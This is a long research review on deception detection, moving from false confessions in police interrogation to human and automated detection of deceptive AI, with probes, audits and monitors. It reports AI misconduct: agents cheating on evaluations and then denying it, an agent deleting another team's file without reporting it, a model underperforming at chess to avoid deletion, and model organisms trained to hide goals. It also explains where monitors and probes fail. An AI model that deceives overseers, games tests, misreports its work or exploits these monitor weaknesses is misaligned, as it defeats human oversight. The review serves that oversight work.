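Innocent people sometimes confess, so even a confession does not prove that a suspect's earlier denials were lies. Kassin and colleagues report that full or partial confessions formed part of the evidence in 20–25% of cases in which DNA later cleared a convicted person.

In 1989, someone raped a woman in New York's Central Park and beat her almost to death. Five boys aged 14 to 16 confessed within 72 hours. Kassin (2006), in *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations*, writes that courts convicted them solely on those confessions, and that the woman had no memory of the attack. In 2002 a convicted rapist confessed to the attack, and DNA confirmed his account.

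The process often begins when an investigator wrongly decides that a suspect is lying. In the accusatory style of interrogation, which is common in the United States, investigators first interview suspects in a fairly neutral way, then interrogate the ones they think are lying to get a confession. Officers judge denials poorly, so the people they interrogate can be innocent. Yet investigators have often told Kassin that their methods don't endanger innocent people because they don't interrogate innocent people. Once investigators presume that a suspect is guilty, they may treat further denials as more lies and increase the pressure.

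False evidence can lead innocent people to confess. In a 1996 experiment, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had pressed. Among students who had been typing at a slow pace, 35% signed a confession. That rose to 89% when another participant, secretly working with the researchers, claimed to have seen them press the key. Confessing carried little risk, so these rates don't predict how many people would admit to murder.

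Interrogators can also minimise blame, for instance by suggesting that the suspect made an understandable mistake. Melissa Russano and colleagues tested this in 2005 with students working on logic problems. Some had helped another student with a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and others had not. An interrogator accused all of them of cheating and asked them to sign a confession. The last column of the table shows what share of confessions would be true if half the suspects were guilty.

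| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Confessions that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 88% |
| Offering a deal | 72% | 14% | 84% |
| Minimising blame | 81% | 18% | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 67% |

Using both tactics nearly doubled the share of guilty students who confessed, but it increased false confessions about sevenfold. An interrogator who counted only confessions would have considered this a great success. Catlin, Wilson and colleagues set a better standard, by which the best method produces the most true confessions and the fewest false ones.

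In an information-gathering interview, the interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and compares the answers with the evidence, without assuming that the suspect is guilty. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods and their effects*, pooled laboratory experiments on this approach and on accusatory methods. Accusatory methods increased both true and false confessions compared with direct questioning. Information-gathering methods preserved or increased true confessions while reducing false ones.

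Hartwig concludes that PACE, a law passed in 1984 to restrict coercive interrogation in England and Wales, had very little effect on how often suspects confessed, although many British officers believed that it had reduced confessions. This evidence is relevant because police sometimes worry that a gentler approach will let guilty people escape. In the studies Hartwig reviewed, 61% and 68% of suspects confessed or made admissions before the change, and 59%, 55% and 46% did so afterwards. The two lowest figures came from samples with more serious cases, in which suspects confess less often anyway. The samples are too different to rule out a modest decline, and none of these rates separates true confessions from false ones.

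Innocent suspects may not protect themselves well, because many assume that their innocence is obvious. In Hartwig's trial of training interviewers to use evidence, 81% of the innocent suspects who faced an untrained interviewer expected to be believed, but only 57% were. Among those who faced a trained interviewer, 85% expected to be believed and the same percentage were. Careful use of evidence can therefore protect honest people as well as expose liars, provided the interviewer doesn't invent any of it.

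### Conditions for success

These methods rely on conditions that experimenters can arrange but investigators often can't. Anyone who wanted to use the methods on an AI system would first need to examine each of these conditions.

- The suspect must not know what evidence the investigator has. News reports, a lawyer or a careless question may reveal it. As *Strategic disclosure of evidence* points out, European law requires police to inform suspects of the accusation behind their detention. This doesn't oblige them to reveal every piece of evidence immediately, but it may tell a guilty person which facts to explain.

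- The evidence must be accurate. If the witness confused Erik with another customer, his honest denial will conflict with it. The more carefully the interviewer closes off other explanations, the more guilty he will seem.

- Suspects who support each other's stories must be unable to confer about the questions. Separate rooms help only if the first person interviewed can't warn the second. Suspects who have had weeks to prepare may also have thought of questions that the interviewer expected to surprise them.

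- An honest person must have a reasonably stable memory of a particular event. Erik should remember whether he moved a briefcase yesterday. He might not remember a year later, and if he visits the shop every day he could easily confuse one visit with another.

- A guilty suspect must have something to lose by telling the truth. Someone who doesn't mind admitting that he was in the shop has no reason to hide it, so there will be no contradiction to find. High stakes can also work against the investigator, because a frightened liar may put more effort into preparing details that survive a check.

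In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues argue that laboratory methods for disclosing evidence need to be adapted before police use them in investigations, and they drew on the experience of homicide and robbery investigators to adapt them. An interviewer may, for example, need to find out where a missing person is, and waiting for the suspect to contradict the evidence could then be the wrong priority.

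## How well do people notice when an AI deceives them, and what does this mean for human review?

People seem to be about as bad at spotting a deceptive AI as they are at spotting a deceptive person. In a public game, players who questioned two chatbots identified the deceptive one 56.6% of the time. In other experiments, people kept accepting advice from an AI that was always wrong unless they saw the right answers afterwards. Where deception is rare, a reviewer this bad at spotting signs of dishonesty would mostly flag honest work. Checking the AI's claims would probably work much better, but most of the evidence for that comes from research on human liars.

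### Questioning two chatbots

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game run for three days at an Italian science festival. The player reads about an offence, such as an abusive email sent from a festival's own account, and questions two AI agents about it. The innocent agent has to answer truthfully. The guilty one may lie, but it can also tell the truth when that seems more convincing, so no single trick question can identify it. The player can ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, and were instructed to persuade the player to spare them.

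Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so they probably did slightly better than guessing. Players who asked all eight questions did no better, choosing correctly 56.4% of the time.

None of the common strategies helped either. In 37% of games the player accused an agent outright, and accuracy in those games was 50.6%, compared with 60.2% in the rest. In 43% of games the player asked about a specific fact, such as a time or an access log, and accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 59.5% in the rest. Both gaps could be due to chance, and players chose their own strategies, so accusing an agent may not have caused anyone to do worse. But it is surprising that questions about facts didn't help, given how well they work in police interviews.

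The likely reason is that players had no evidence of their own. A player who asked about the access logs got only the agent's description of them, which a guilty agent could invent. By contrast, the Swedish police trainees who correctly judged 85% of suspects had a case file that the suspects had not seen.

The agents did differ in how they wrote. The guilty one answered with a question three times as often as the innocent one (0.36 per reply, against 0.12). It also hedged more often (in 30% of its replies, against 17%) and wrote slightly shorter replies (71 words, against 75). A statistical formula that combined these features with the use of ellipses identified the guilty agent in 75.6% of games. Simply choosing the agent that had used fewer words was right in 60.8%.

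Candussio and colleagues correctly conclude that players missed a detectable signal, but the formula that found it had learned from hundreds of games in which the answer was known, an advantage the players lacked. The researchers tested the formula on games it had not learned from, which many studies of human cues fail to do, but not on another AI model or other stories. The formula for spotting false pleas over missing relatives was right 90% of the time at first but less accurate on new cases. The game formula, which relies on questions and hedging, could fail in the same way on a model that uses them differently.

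### A fair comparison with the human average

The players' 56.6% is slightly higher than the 54% that people average when judging one another, but the game was an easier kind of test. Someone judging a single statement has to decide how suspicious it must seem before they call it a lie, and most judges set that threshold so high that they miss more than half the lies. A player who knows that exactly one of two agents is guilty can pick the more suspicious one without setting a threshold, so truth bias doesn't lower their accuracy.

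Signal detection theory converts one kind of score into the other. Suppose a judge's impressions of liars and truth-tellers follow two bell curves of equal width, a distance d′ apart. The impressions of one liar and one truth-teller will then differ by d′ on average, and that difference varies √2 times as much as a single impression does. The chance of picking the right one is therefore:

accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

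Φ, the inverse of the z function, converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The pooled human d′ of 0.20 gives Φ(0.14), or 55.6%. Bond and DePaulo's mean of 0.24 gives 56.7%. The festival players scored almost exactly what we would expect average judges of human liars to score on such a task. By the same conversion, the formula's 75.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98, which would mean about 69% accuracy on single statements.

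The players only matched the human average, which is rather disappointing given their advantages. They could ask whatever they liked and compare the answers side by side, while the judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies mostly watched a stranger for under a minute.

The festival setting limits what we can conclude from these results. The players were visitors of all ages with no training and nothing at stake. The game didn't record who was playing, so one visitor may have played several of the 415 games. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% on a story about a villain disguised as a superhero to 59.9% on the email story, but chance could explain the difference. GPT-4.1 was also playing a guilty character on instructions, which is very different from an AI system hiding something it did. We can't tell from this game whether players would be better or worse at detecting that kind of deception.

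### Advice from an AI that is always wrong

Reviewers usually deal with the same AI system many times, so they might learn whether to trust it even if they can't judge any single answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, one at a time, and answered again. The adviser was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to say false things. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants saw the correct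 answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. It leaves out the groups whose adviser had been right half the time.

| Fifth question | Saw the correct answers? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
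| One they were sure about, and had right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about, and had right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most informative because it assigned 420 students to the groups at random and gave the adviser a harder task. The students' original answers to the last question were correct, and they were 95% confident in them on average. Students who got feedback learned to ignore an adviser that had misled them four times. Without feedback, an adviser with that record still talked 48% of students out of their correct answer. An adviser with a perfect record did the same to 38%, which is not significantly different, so these students apparently hadn't learned which kind of adviser they had.

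Feedback also made people easier to deceive once they had seen that the adviser was reliable. In the third experiment, the AI was right four times and then always wrong on the last question. With feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer because of the AI, compared with 38% without it. This is a problem for anyone overseeing a system that is honest nearly all the time, because reviewers will learn to trust it in the same way.

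Participants were not allowed to look anything up, and the researchers excluded those who admitted doing so. Participants had also read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. The experiments therefore measure how well people resist a persuasive argument using only what they already know. This is a fair model of a reviewer who reads an AI's explanation and decides whether it sounds right. A reviewer who can test the claim is much better able to judge it.

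People's existing knowledge gave them some protection. In the second experiment, participants first discussed a question they felt sure about. When the adviser disagreed with them, it won over 88% of them when arguing for the truth and 54% when arguing for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, true and false arguments worked equally well. The pattern was less clear in the third experiment, where the gap hardly appeared in the first conversation and grew later. Jones and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, but it makes sense that people resist falsehoods better on subjects they know.

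Participants also couldn't tell whether their adviser was mistaken or deceiving them. In the first experiment, feedback helped those with the always-wrong adviser notice its false statements. But when they rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them, the averages were nearly the same, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

### Trust in machines and in people

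The fourth experiment compared AI advisers, now running on GPT-5, with human advisers who had the same instructions, including to argue for wrong answers. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

These figures measure persuasion, and people may follow advice for reasons other than trust. Participants also rated the AI as more reliable. They weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and the human advisers were often arguing about physics they didn't understand. The result may therefore reflect better arguments more than any special trust in AI.

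Human advisers were much less persuasive when they defended false answers. In the last conversation, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, so unlike the human advisers, it persuaded people of false answers more often than not. Its success rate fell less than theirs, but the difference was not significant, so arguing for false answers may reduce GPT-5's success as much as it reduces people's.

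Confident delivery may be part of the reason. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had AI models write deceptive answers and rate how firmly they could defend each one. Student readers then saw pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without the ratings, and picked the one they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of comparisons, they picked the answer that the model had rated as easier to defend. This suggests that readers would be most inclined to follow the deceptive answers that an AI defends most firmly, but it doesn't prove that confidence attracted them, because those answers may have differed in other ways too.

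A bare assertion is less persuasive than a conversation. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 17% of participants who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer switched to it on the last question, compared with 42% of those who discussed it. Reviewers might therefore do better to examine an AI's work before they read its explanation. None of these experiments tested that approach, but it would take very little extra effort.

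### Adding a lie detector

Reviewers increasingly work alongside automated monitors that flag suspicious outputs. In an experiment where the lies came from people, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that a person and a detector together did not outperform the better of the two alone.

The 373 participants read accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, and half of the accounts were partly invented. With each account, they saw a slider showing the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, from certainly a lie to certainly true, and gave their own verdict on another slider. The researchers had made up the detector and produced its verdicts from the known answers, so that it was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

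Participants who had the accurate detector achieved an AUROC of 0.76, considerably worse than the 0.90 the detector would have scored alone. With the poor detector they scored 0.57, not significantly better than its own 0.54. They resisted accusations in particular. On a 100-point scale, they moved verdicts of "lie" an average of 19 points towards "truth", but moved verdicts of "truth" only 5 points towards "lie". They adjusted confident accusations the most.

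Some of that last effect could come from the scale itself, since a verdict at the end of a scale leaves more room to move away from it. But confident "truth" verdicts left just as much room, and corrections to "truth" verdicts did not get significantly larger as the detector's confidence rose. Loconte and colleagues think people may believe others by default and dislike calling someone a liar. Overconfidence also contributed, as participants who thought they could outperform the detector departed further from its verdicts.

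It is less clear that the participants were wrong to distrust confident accusations in particular. The researchers assigned the detector's confidence at random, so its confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than its hesitant ones. Rejecting confident accusations would do more damage with a real detector that was more accurate when it was more confident.

The finding fits a 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues describe. Software alone classified 69% of statements correctly, and accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule it. It is unknown whether people would be as reluctant to accept an accusation against an AI. They may be less so, because calling a chatbot a liar has few social consequences.

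### A review queue, worked through

How useful this level of skill is to an organisation depends on how common deception is. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are deceptive, and a reviewer judges whether each one is honest. If the reviewer matches the pooled rates from research on people, they will catch 47% of the deceptive outputs and wrongly doubt 39% of the honest ones.

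- Of the 100 deceptive outputs, the reviewer flags 47 and passes 53.
- Of the 9,900 honest outputs, the reviewer flags 3,861.
- That makes 3,908 flagged outputs, of which 47, or 1.2%, are deceptive.

Someone would have to investigate 83 flagged outputs for every deceptive one they found. Of the outputs that passed, 0.9% would be deceptive, only slightly less than the 1% before review.

The same reviewer looks far better when deception is common:

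| Share of outputs that are deceptive | Flagged | Deceptive outputs among them | Share of flags that are right | Deceptive outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 3,906 | 38 | 1.0% | 42 |
| 1% | 3,908 | 47 | 1.2% | 53 |
| 50% | 4,300 | 2,350 | 55% | 2,650 |
| 62.8% | 4,402 | 2,952 | 67% | 3,328 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. They are about 1.2 times (47/39) as likely to flag a deceptive output as an honest one, so a flag multiplies the odds of deception by about 1.2, whatever those odds were before. Where two-thirds of the reviewer's flags are right, random flags would have been right 63% of the time, so a manager who looked only at the share of correct flags might overrate the reviewer.

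Telling the reviewer to flag only the worst cases doesn't solve the problem. With a d′ of 0.20, a reviewer cautious enough to flag just 1% of honest outputs would catch fewer than 2% of the deceptive ones. That means 99 false alarms and one or two catches. Much greater skill would still leave most flags wrong. The Swedish trainees with evidence to work from caught 86% of liars and wrongly doubted 15% of honest suspects. At those rates, a reviewer would raise 1,571 flags, of which 86, or 5.5%, would be right. For half the flags to be right, a reviewer who caught 47 of the deceptive outputs could wrongly flag only 47 of the 9,900 honest ones, a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

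This arithmetic also makes the resistance to the lie detector look more reasonable. Half the statements in that experiment were lies, so an accusation from the accurate detector was right about 89% of the time. In a queue of 10,000 outputs where 1% are deceptive, the same detector would raise 89 correct flags and 1,089 false ones, so a reviewer who doubted any particular flag would usually be correct. But reviewers who dismiss flags on instinct, without investigating them, risk dismissing the 89 real cases too.

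The rates in this example come from people who were judging other people and knew that some of them were lying. If truth-default theory is right, a reviewer who wasn't warned about deception would flag almost nothing, so the queue would be shorter but most of the deception would go undetected.

### How common is the problem?

The best recent figures for misbehaviour by AI agents concern cheating, which only partly overlaps with lying. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating benchmark covering 20 models. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Rates also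 differed a good deal between models from the same company. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

For illustration, the first and last rows of the review table use the two extremes and assume that every run with cheating produced one deceptive report. Faisal explains that the test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, meets a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. An agent could do any of these and then report exactly what it had done, or it could do its job properly and lie about something else.

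In one ambiguous test case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. This was deception by omission if the agent kept quiet so that people would go on believing nothing was wrong, but carelessness if it never registered that the file mattered to anyone. The missing report alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

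Asking the agent directly makes the distinction easier to draw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some of those denials may have been honest errors, since a model can misjudge whether a shortcut broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the cheating rate of one of the five, GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, not only the hacking tests.

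Measured rates of cheating also depend on how closely auditors look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on a well-known set of hacking problems, with 1,518 records of the models' work examined individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of records and in 3.4% of successful ones. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but counting differences alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. In the 2026 audit, a strict warning reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after some of the warnings.

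An organisation therefore can't use a public ranking to estimate its own base rate of deception, because the rate depends on the model, the task and the instructions. If the rate is near the low end, reviewers who rely on their impressions will flag thousands of honest responses along with a few deceptive ones.

### Feedback on known cases

The experiments on AI advice directly tested only one remedy, feedback, and it worked within limits. People who saw the right answers learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong. A team that reviews AI outputs could provide similar feedback by planting cases with known answers in the queue and showing reviewers which ones they got right.

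That would probably not make them better at detecting dishonesty, since feedback of this kind did little for the trainees in the studies that Hauch and colleagues pooled. The two findings are compatible because students who discovered that their adviser had misled them four times in a row only had to remember that this adviser was unreliable, and could do so without knowing what a false argument sounds like.

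Such learning is quick when the source is always wrong but slow when it is usually right. If 1% of a system's outputs are deceptive, a reviewer who checks four of them has about a 4% chance of seeing a deceptive one. The reviewer would most likely see four honest answers and become more trusting, as the students with the reliable adviser did.

Planted cases are more useful for measuring the reviewers. If a team catches 20 of 50 planted lies and flags 40 of 100 outputs known to be honest, it flags both at the same 40% rate, so its flags carry no information. A test can reveal this before a missed lie causes harm. The planted lies need to resemble real ones, and reviewers shouldn't be able to score well by recognising the style of the person who wrote them.

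### Random audits

An audit means taking a random sample of outputs and establishing the truth about each, however long that takes. If 1% of outputs are deceptive, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one deceptive output. If a thorough audit of 300 outputs finds no deception, the true rate is probably below 1%.

Auditing outputs that reviewers have flagged is barely more efficient than auditing a random sample if the reviewers have ordinary human skill at detecting deception. A random 300 outputs would contain three deceptive ones on average, and 300 flagged outputs would contain 3.6. For that gain, the organisation would have to pay someone to read all 10,000 outputs, and it would lose the unbiased estimate a random sample gives of how often its system deceives people.

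A random audit can't catch most individual lies. It would find about three of the 100, and missing the rest is acceptable if each does little harm and the aim is to decide whether the system is fit to use. Where a single deceptive output could be disastrous, someone has to check every output of that kind. Audits also have to continue after a long run of good results, because the third experiment on AI advice suggests that people are easiest to mislead at that point.

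None of this has the direct experimental support that feedback has. The sample sizes follow from probability theory and assume that auditors can discover the truth about each output they check. The audits of hacking tests suggest that less thorough audits may miss it.

### Checking claims instead of sincerity

A reviewer could stop trying to judge whether the AI is honest. Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a fault and that all the tests passed. If the review form includes the question "Does this report seem truthful?", the reviewer has to make the kind of judgment that people are bad at. An instruction to run the tests and write down the result avoids relying on their impressions. The reviewer also doesn't have to separate mistakes from deception, which the students could not do even after four proven falsehoods, because someone needs to know the report is wrong in either case.

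The case for this is an inference from research on people. Judges of human speakers became much more accurate when they had outside information, which is also how people mostly uncover everyday lies. None of the experiments on AI deception compared reviewers who checked claims with reviewers who judged sincerity. In the detective game, players who asked about facts but could verify nothing did no better than the rest, which suggests that asking factual questions may not help reviewers who can't check the answers.

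Records from real use are encouraging, though they include only incidents that somebody discovered and would omit any in which an agent successfully hid its actions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

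The same approach suits flags from an automated monitor. If reviewers tend to dismiss flags readily, a rule could require them to record what they checked before dismissing one. They would still reject most flags when deception is rare, as they should, but someone else could inspect their reasons.

### Would expert reviewers do better?

The people in these experiments were festival visitors, psychology students and paid online participants. By contrast, a programmer who reviews AI-written code for a living knows the subject, can run the program, and may have seen the same model fail before. In the research on AI advice, people resisted false arguments better when they felt sure of the answer, which suggests that knowing the subject would help.

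There are two reasons not to expect too much from programmers' expertise in catching false reports from an AI. Students who were right, and 95% confident, still gave way to a wrong argument from an adviser they had learned to rely on. And experience has not made police officers better at detecting lies when they judge strangers by their demeanor. If programmers turn out to be good at catching false reports, it will probably be because they ran the code. That would be easy to test by giving two groups of programmers the same reports, some of them false, and letting only one group run the code.

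## Does reading an AI's words, reasoning or internal activity work better than reading a person?

Whether reading an AI works better than reading a person depends on the lie. When researchers instruct a model to lie, typical automated detectors have a balanced accuracy of 81–85%, far above the 54% that people average when judging one another. When researchers train a model to keep a secret, some of the same detectors do no better than guessing. A detector built from one set of lies often picks up features peculiar to that set, as happened with cues to human lying. But researchers can run experiments on a model that would be impossible on a person, and these have begun to produce detectors that work on a wider range of lies.

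### Reading the text

Output text is the easiest thing to inspect, and a reader who knows the subject can learn a lot from it. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies told by models from three families. The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, built its detector around a small model that served as a judge. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a plain list of factual claims, which removes tone and hedging. Finally, it decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the two options in opposite orders, in case it tends to pick whichever comes first.

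This detector reached an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with about 0.57 for people judging human liars. Adding signals from the suspect model's internals raised it only to 0.945. Another team overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with about 0.95 and 0.97. A judge without the preparatory steps scored about 0.96 on one of the contest's two sets of lies but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the other, so the steps made a large difference on the harder set.

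However, the method is mostly fact-checking. It uses what the judge knows as a guide to what the suspect model knows, so it can mistake an honest error for a lie. EleutherAI concedes that the suspect model could have a belief it never puts into words, and finds it unclear how a weak judge could assess a stronger model's claims about new research. The method also needs a claim to check, and a report that deceives by leaving out the important part may contain no false sentences. Current benchmarks hardly cover this kind of deception.

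Some lies leave no trace in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two model organisms deny the same hidden goal. Training had given only one of them that goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. The transcripts had the same form, so someone who read only those could not tell which model was lying. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that text-based monitoring has structural limits and that reading a model's internals is more promising.

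A model's chain of thought can include information that its output leaves out, and human suspects offer nothing comparable. But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research finding that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### How a probe is trained

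A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers train a simple probe on these numbers in four steps:

1. They collect statements that they have labelled as lies or truths.
2. They run the model on each statement and record its numbers at a chosen layer and token.
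3. A program finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for lies and low for truths.
4. They choose a threshold, for instance one at which the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers.

The usual formula turns the weighted sum, s, into a probability:

s = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + … + constant

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Suppose there were only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Then s is (2 × 1.5) + (−1 × 0.5) − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 82%. The probe uses whatever separated the lies from the truths in its training examples, which may have nothing to do with lying.

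The threshold for flagging a response as deceptive is easy to get wrong. An earlier probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

Even a probe that ranks statements very well can miss most lies at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents under pressure, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. In the queue of 10,000 outputs, 100 of them deceptive, the stricter setting would produce about 19 correct flags and 99 false ones. This ratio is far better than a human reviewer's 47 correct flags and 3,861 false ones, but the probe would still miss about four in five lies. The real ratio could be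 worse, because the false alarm rate applies to single turns, and an honest run with many turns has many chances to trigger the probe.

### Lies unlike the training examples

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie can recognise others. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess-playing model was told it would be permanently deleted if its rating rose above a limit, and it chose a poor move and insisted that it was the best available. The researchers gave versions of Gemma 3 extra training to detect whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained each detector on half the kinds of lie and tested it on the other half.

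Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on new kinds. Further training did not close the gap. By the bell-curve calculation, 0.70 to 0.75 corresponds to about 64–68% accuracy on single statements. Hartwig and Bond estimated 67.9% accuracy for formulas that combine human cues, so these detectors had about the same modest accuracy on new kinds of lie.

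Trained detectors mostly transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability also worked on deliberately bad chess, since both involve pretending to be incapable. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other lies barely recognised deliberate underperformance. Larger models with no special training often beat the trained detectors on new material.

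*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what probes detect instead of lying, using tests that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the prompt asks "What is 7+6?" and tells the model to put its answer in square brackets. The true answer is written as (13), which breaks the instruction, and the false one as [11], which follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.40, so they tended to rate the correct answer as the lie. They had apparently learned to recognise disobedience. The remaining probe did well on this test but got another one completely backwards.

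Similarly, three of the four cues that Levine taught judges in his 2005 training experiment pointed the wrong way in the recordings they saw. Reversals also seem to be common among probes. EleutherAI tested five simple probes and found that each was significantly reversed on at least one unfamiliar set of lies.

Unlike most unreliable human cues, this one could be fixed. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the instructions required a false answer, so that following instructions no longer always meant telling the truth. The new probe passed the bracket test perfectly, as expected, since it was designed to. It also did well on a separate task, in which models answered factual questions in the role of a flat-earther, a medieval physician or another character with false beliefs.

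That task exposed another weakness in the earlier probes. Most of them scored well when the false answers came from a character and the true ones from an ordinary assistant, but a probe could do that by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33. The new probe scored 0.98 in both tests. The researchers tested only models with up to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and they expect that other misleading features remain to be found.

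### Lies instilled by training

In most of these experiments, a prompt pushed the model into lying. An overseer has more reason to fear a model that acquired a goal in training and hides it without being told to. The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on lies of this kind.

The researchers began with prompted lies from 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models (correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). This is mildly encouraging, because cleverer human liars presumably aren't easier to catch.

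The researchers then made 13 model organisms with hidden behaviours. One invented citations when asked about AI safety, and another did badly at maths questions in English but answered normally in other languages. To make each one, they wrote instructions describing the behaviour, recorded the model following them on about 2,000 questions, and trained the model on those records with the instructions removed. The finished models reasoned openly about their hidden behaviours in their chain of thought but denied them in their answers.

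The table gives median balanced accuracy on both kinds of lie.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity as the model says whether it lied | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | How strongly the model leans towards "yes" on 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

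Part of the drop comes from badly placed thresholds. The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above truths fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary answers was useless for detecting those lies. The causes also differed between detectors. When the researchers used prompts to produce one of the same secrets, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still failed, which suggests that they couldn't handle that style of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe kept 85% accuracy on the prompted version, so training the secret into the model probably weakened that probe.

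A fourth detector, another AI model called GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better. It read the chain of thought and the answer, then rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10. Its balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 82%. But Cooney and colleagues had discarded every run in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so GPT-5.5 Pro always had a clue to find. The 82% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect lies by a model that keeps the hidden belief out of its reasoning.

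### Broader training data

If detectors fail because their examples are too narrow, a larger and more varied set should help. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including pressured conversations, deception games and agents misreporting the results of their own actions. Half contained a falsehood that the transcript contradicted, so nobody had to guess what the model believed. They also used probes more complex than the weighted sum described above, including a small neural network that combines activity from six layers and many tokens.

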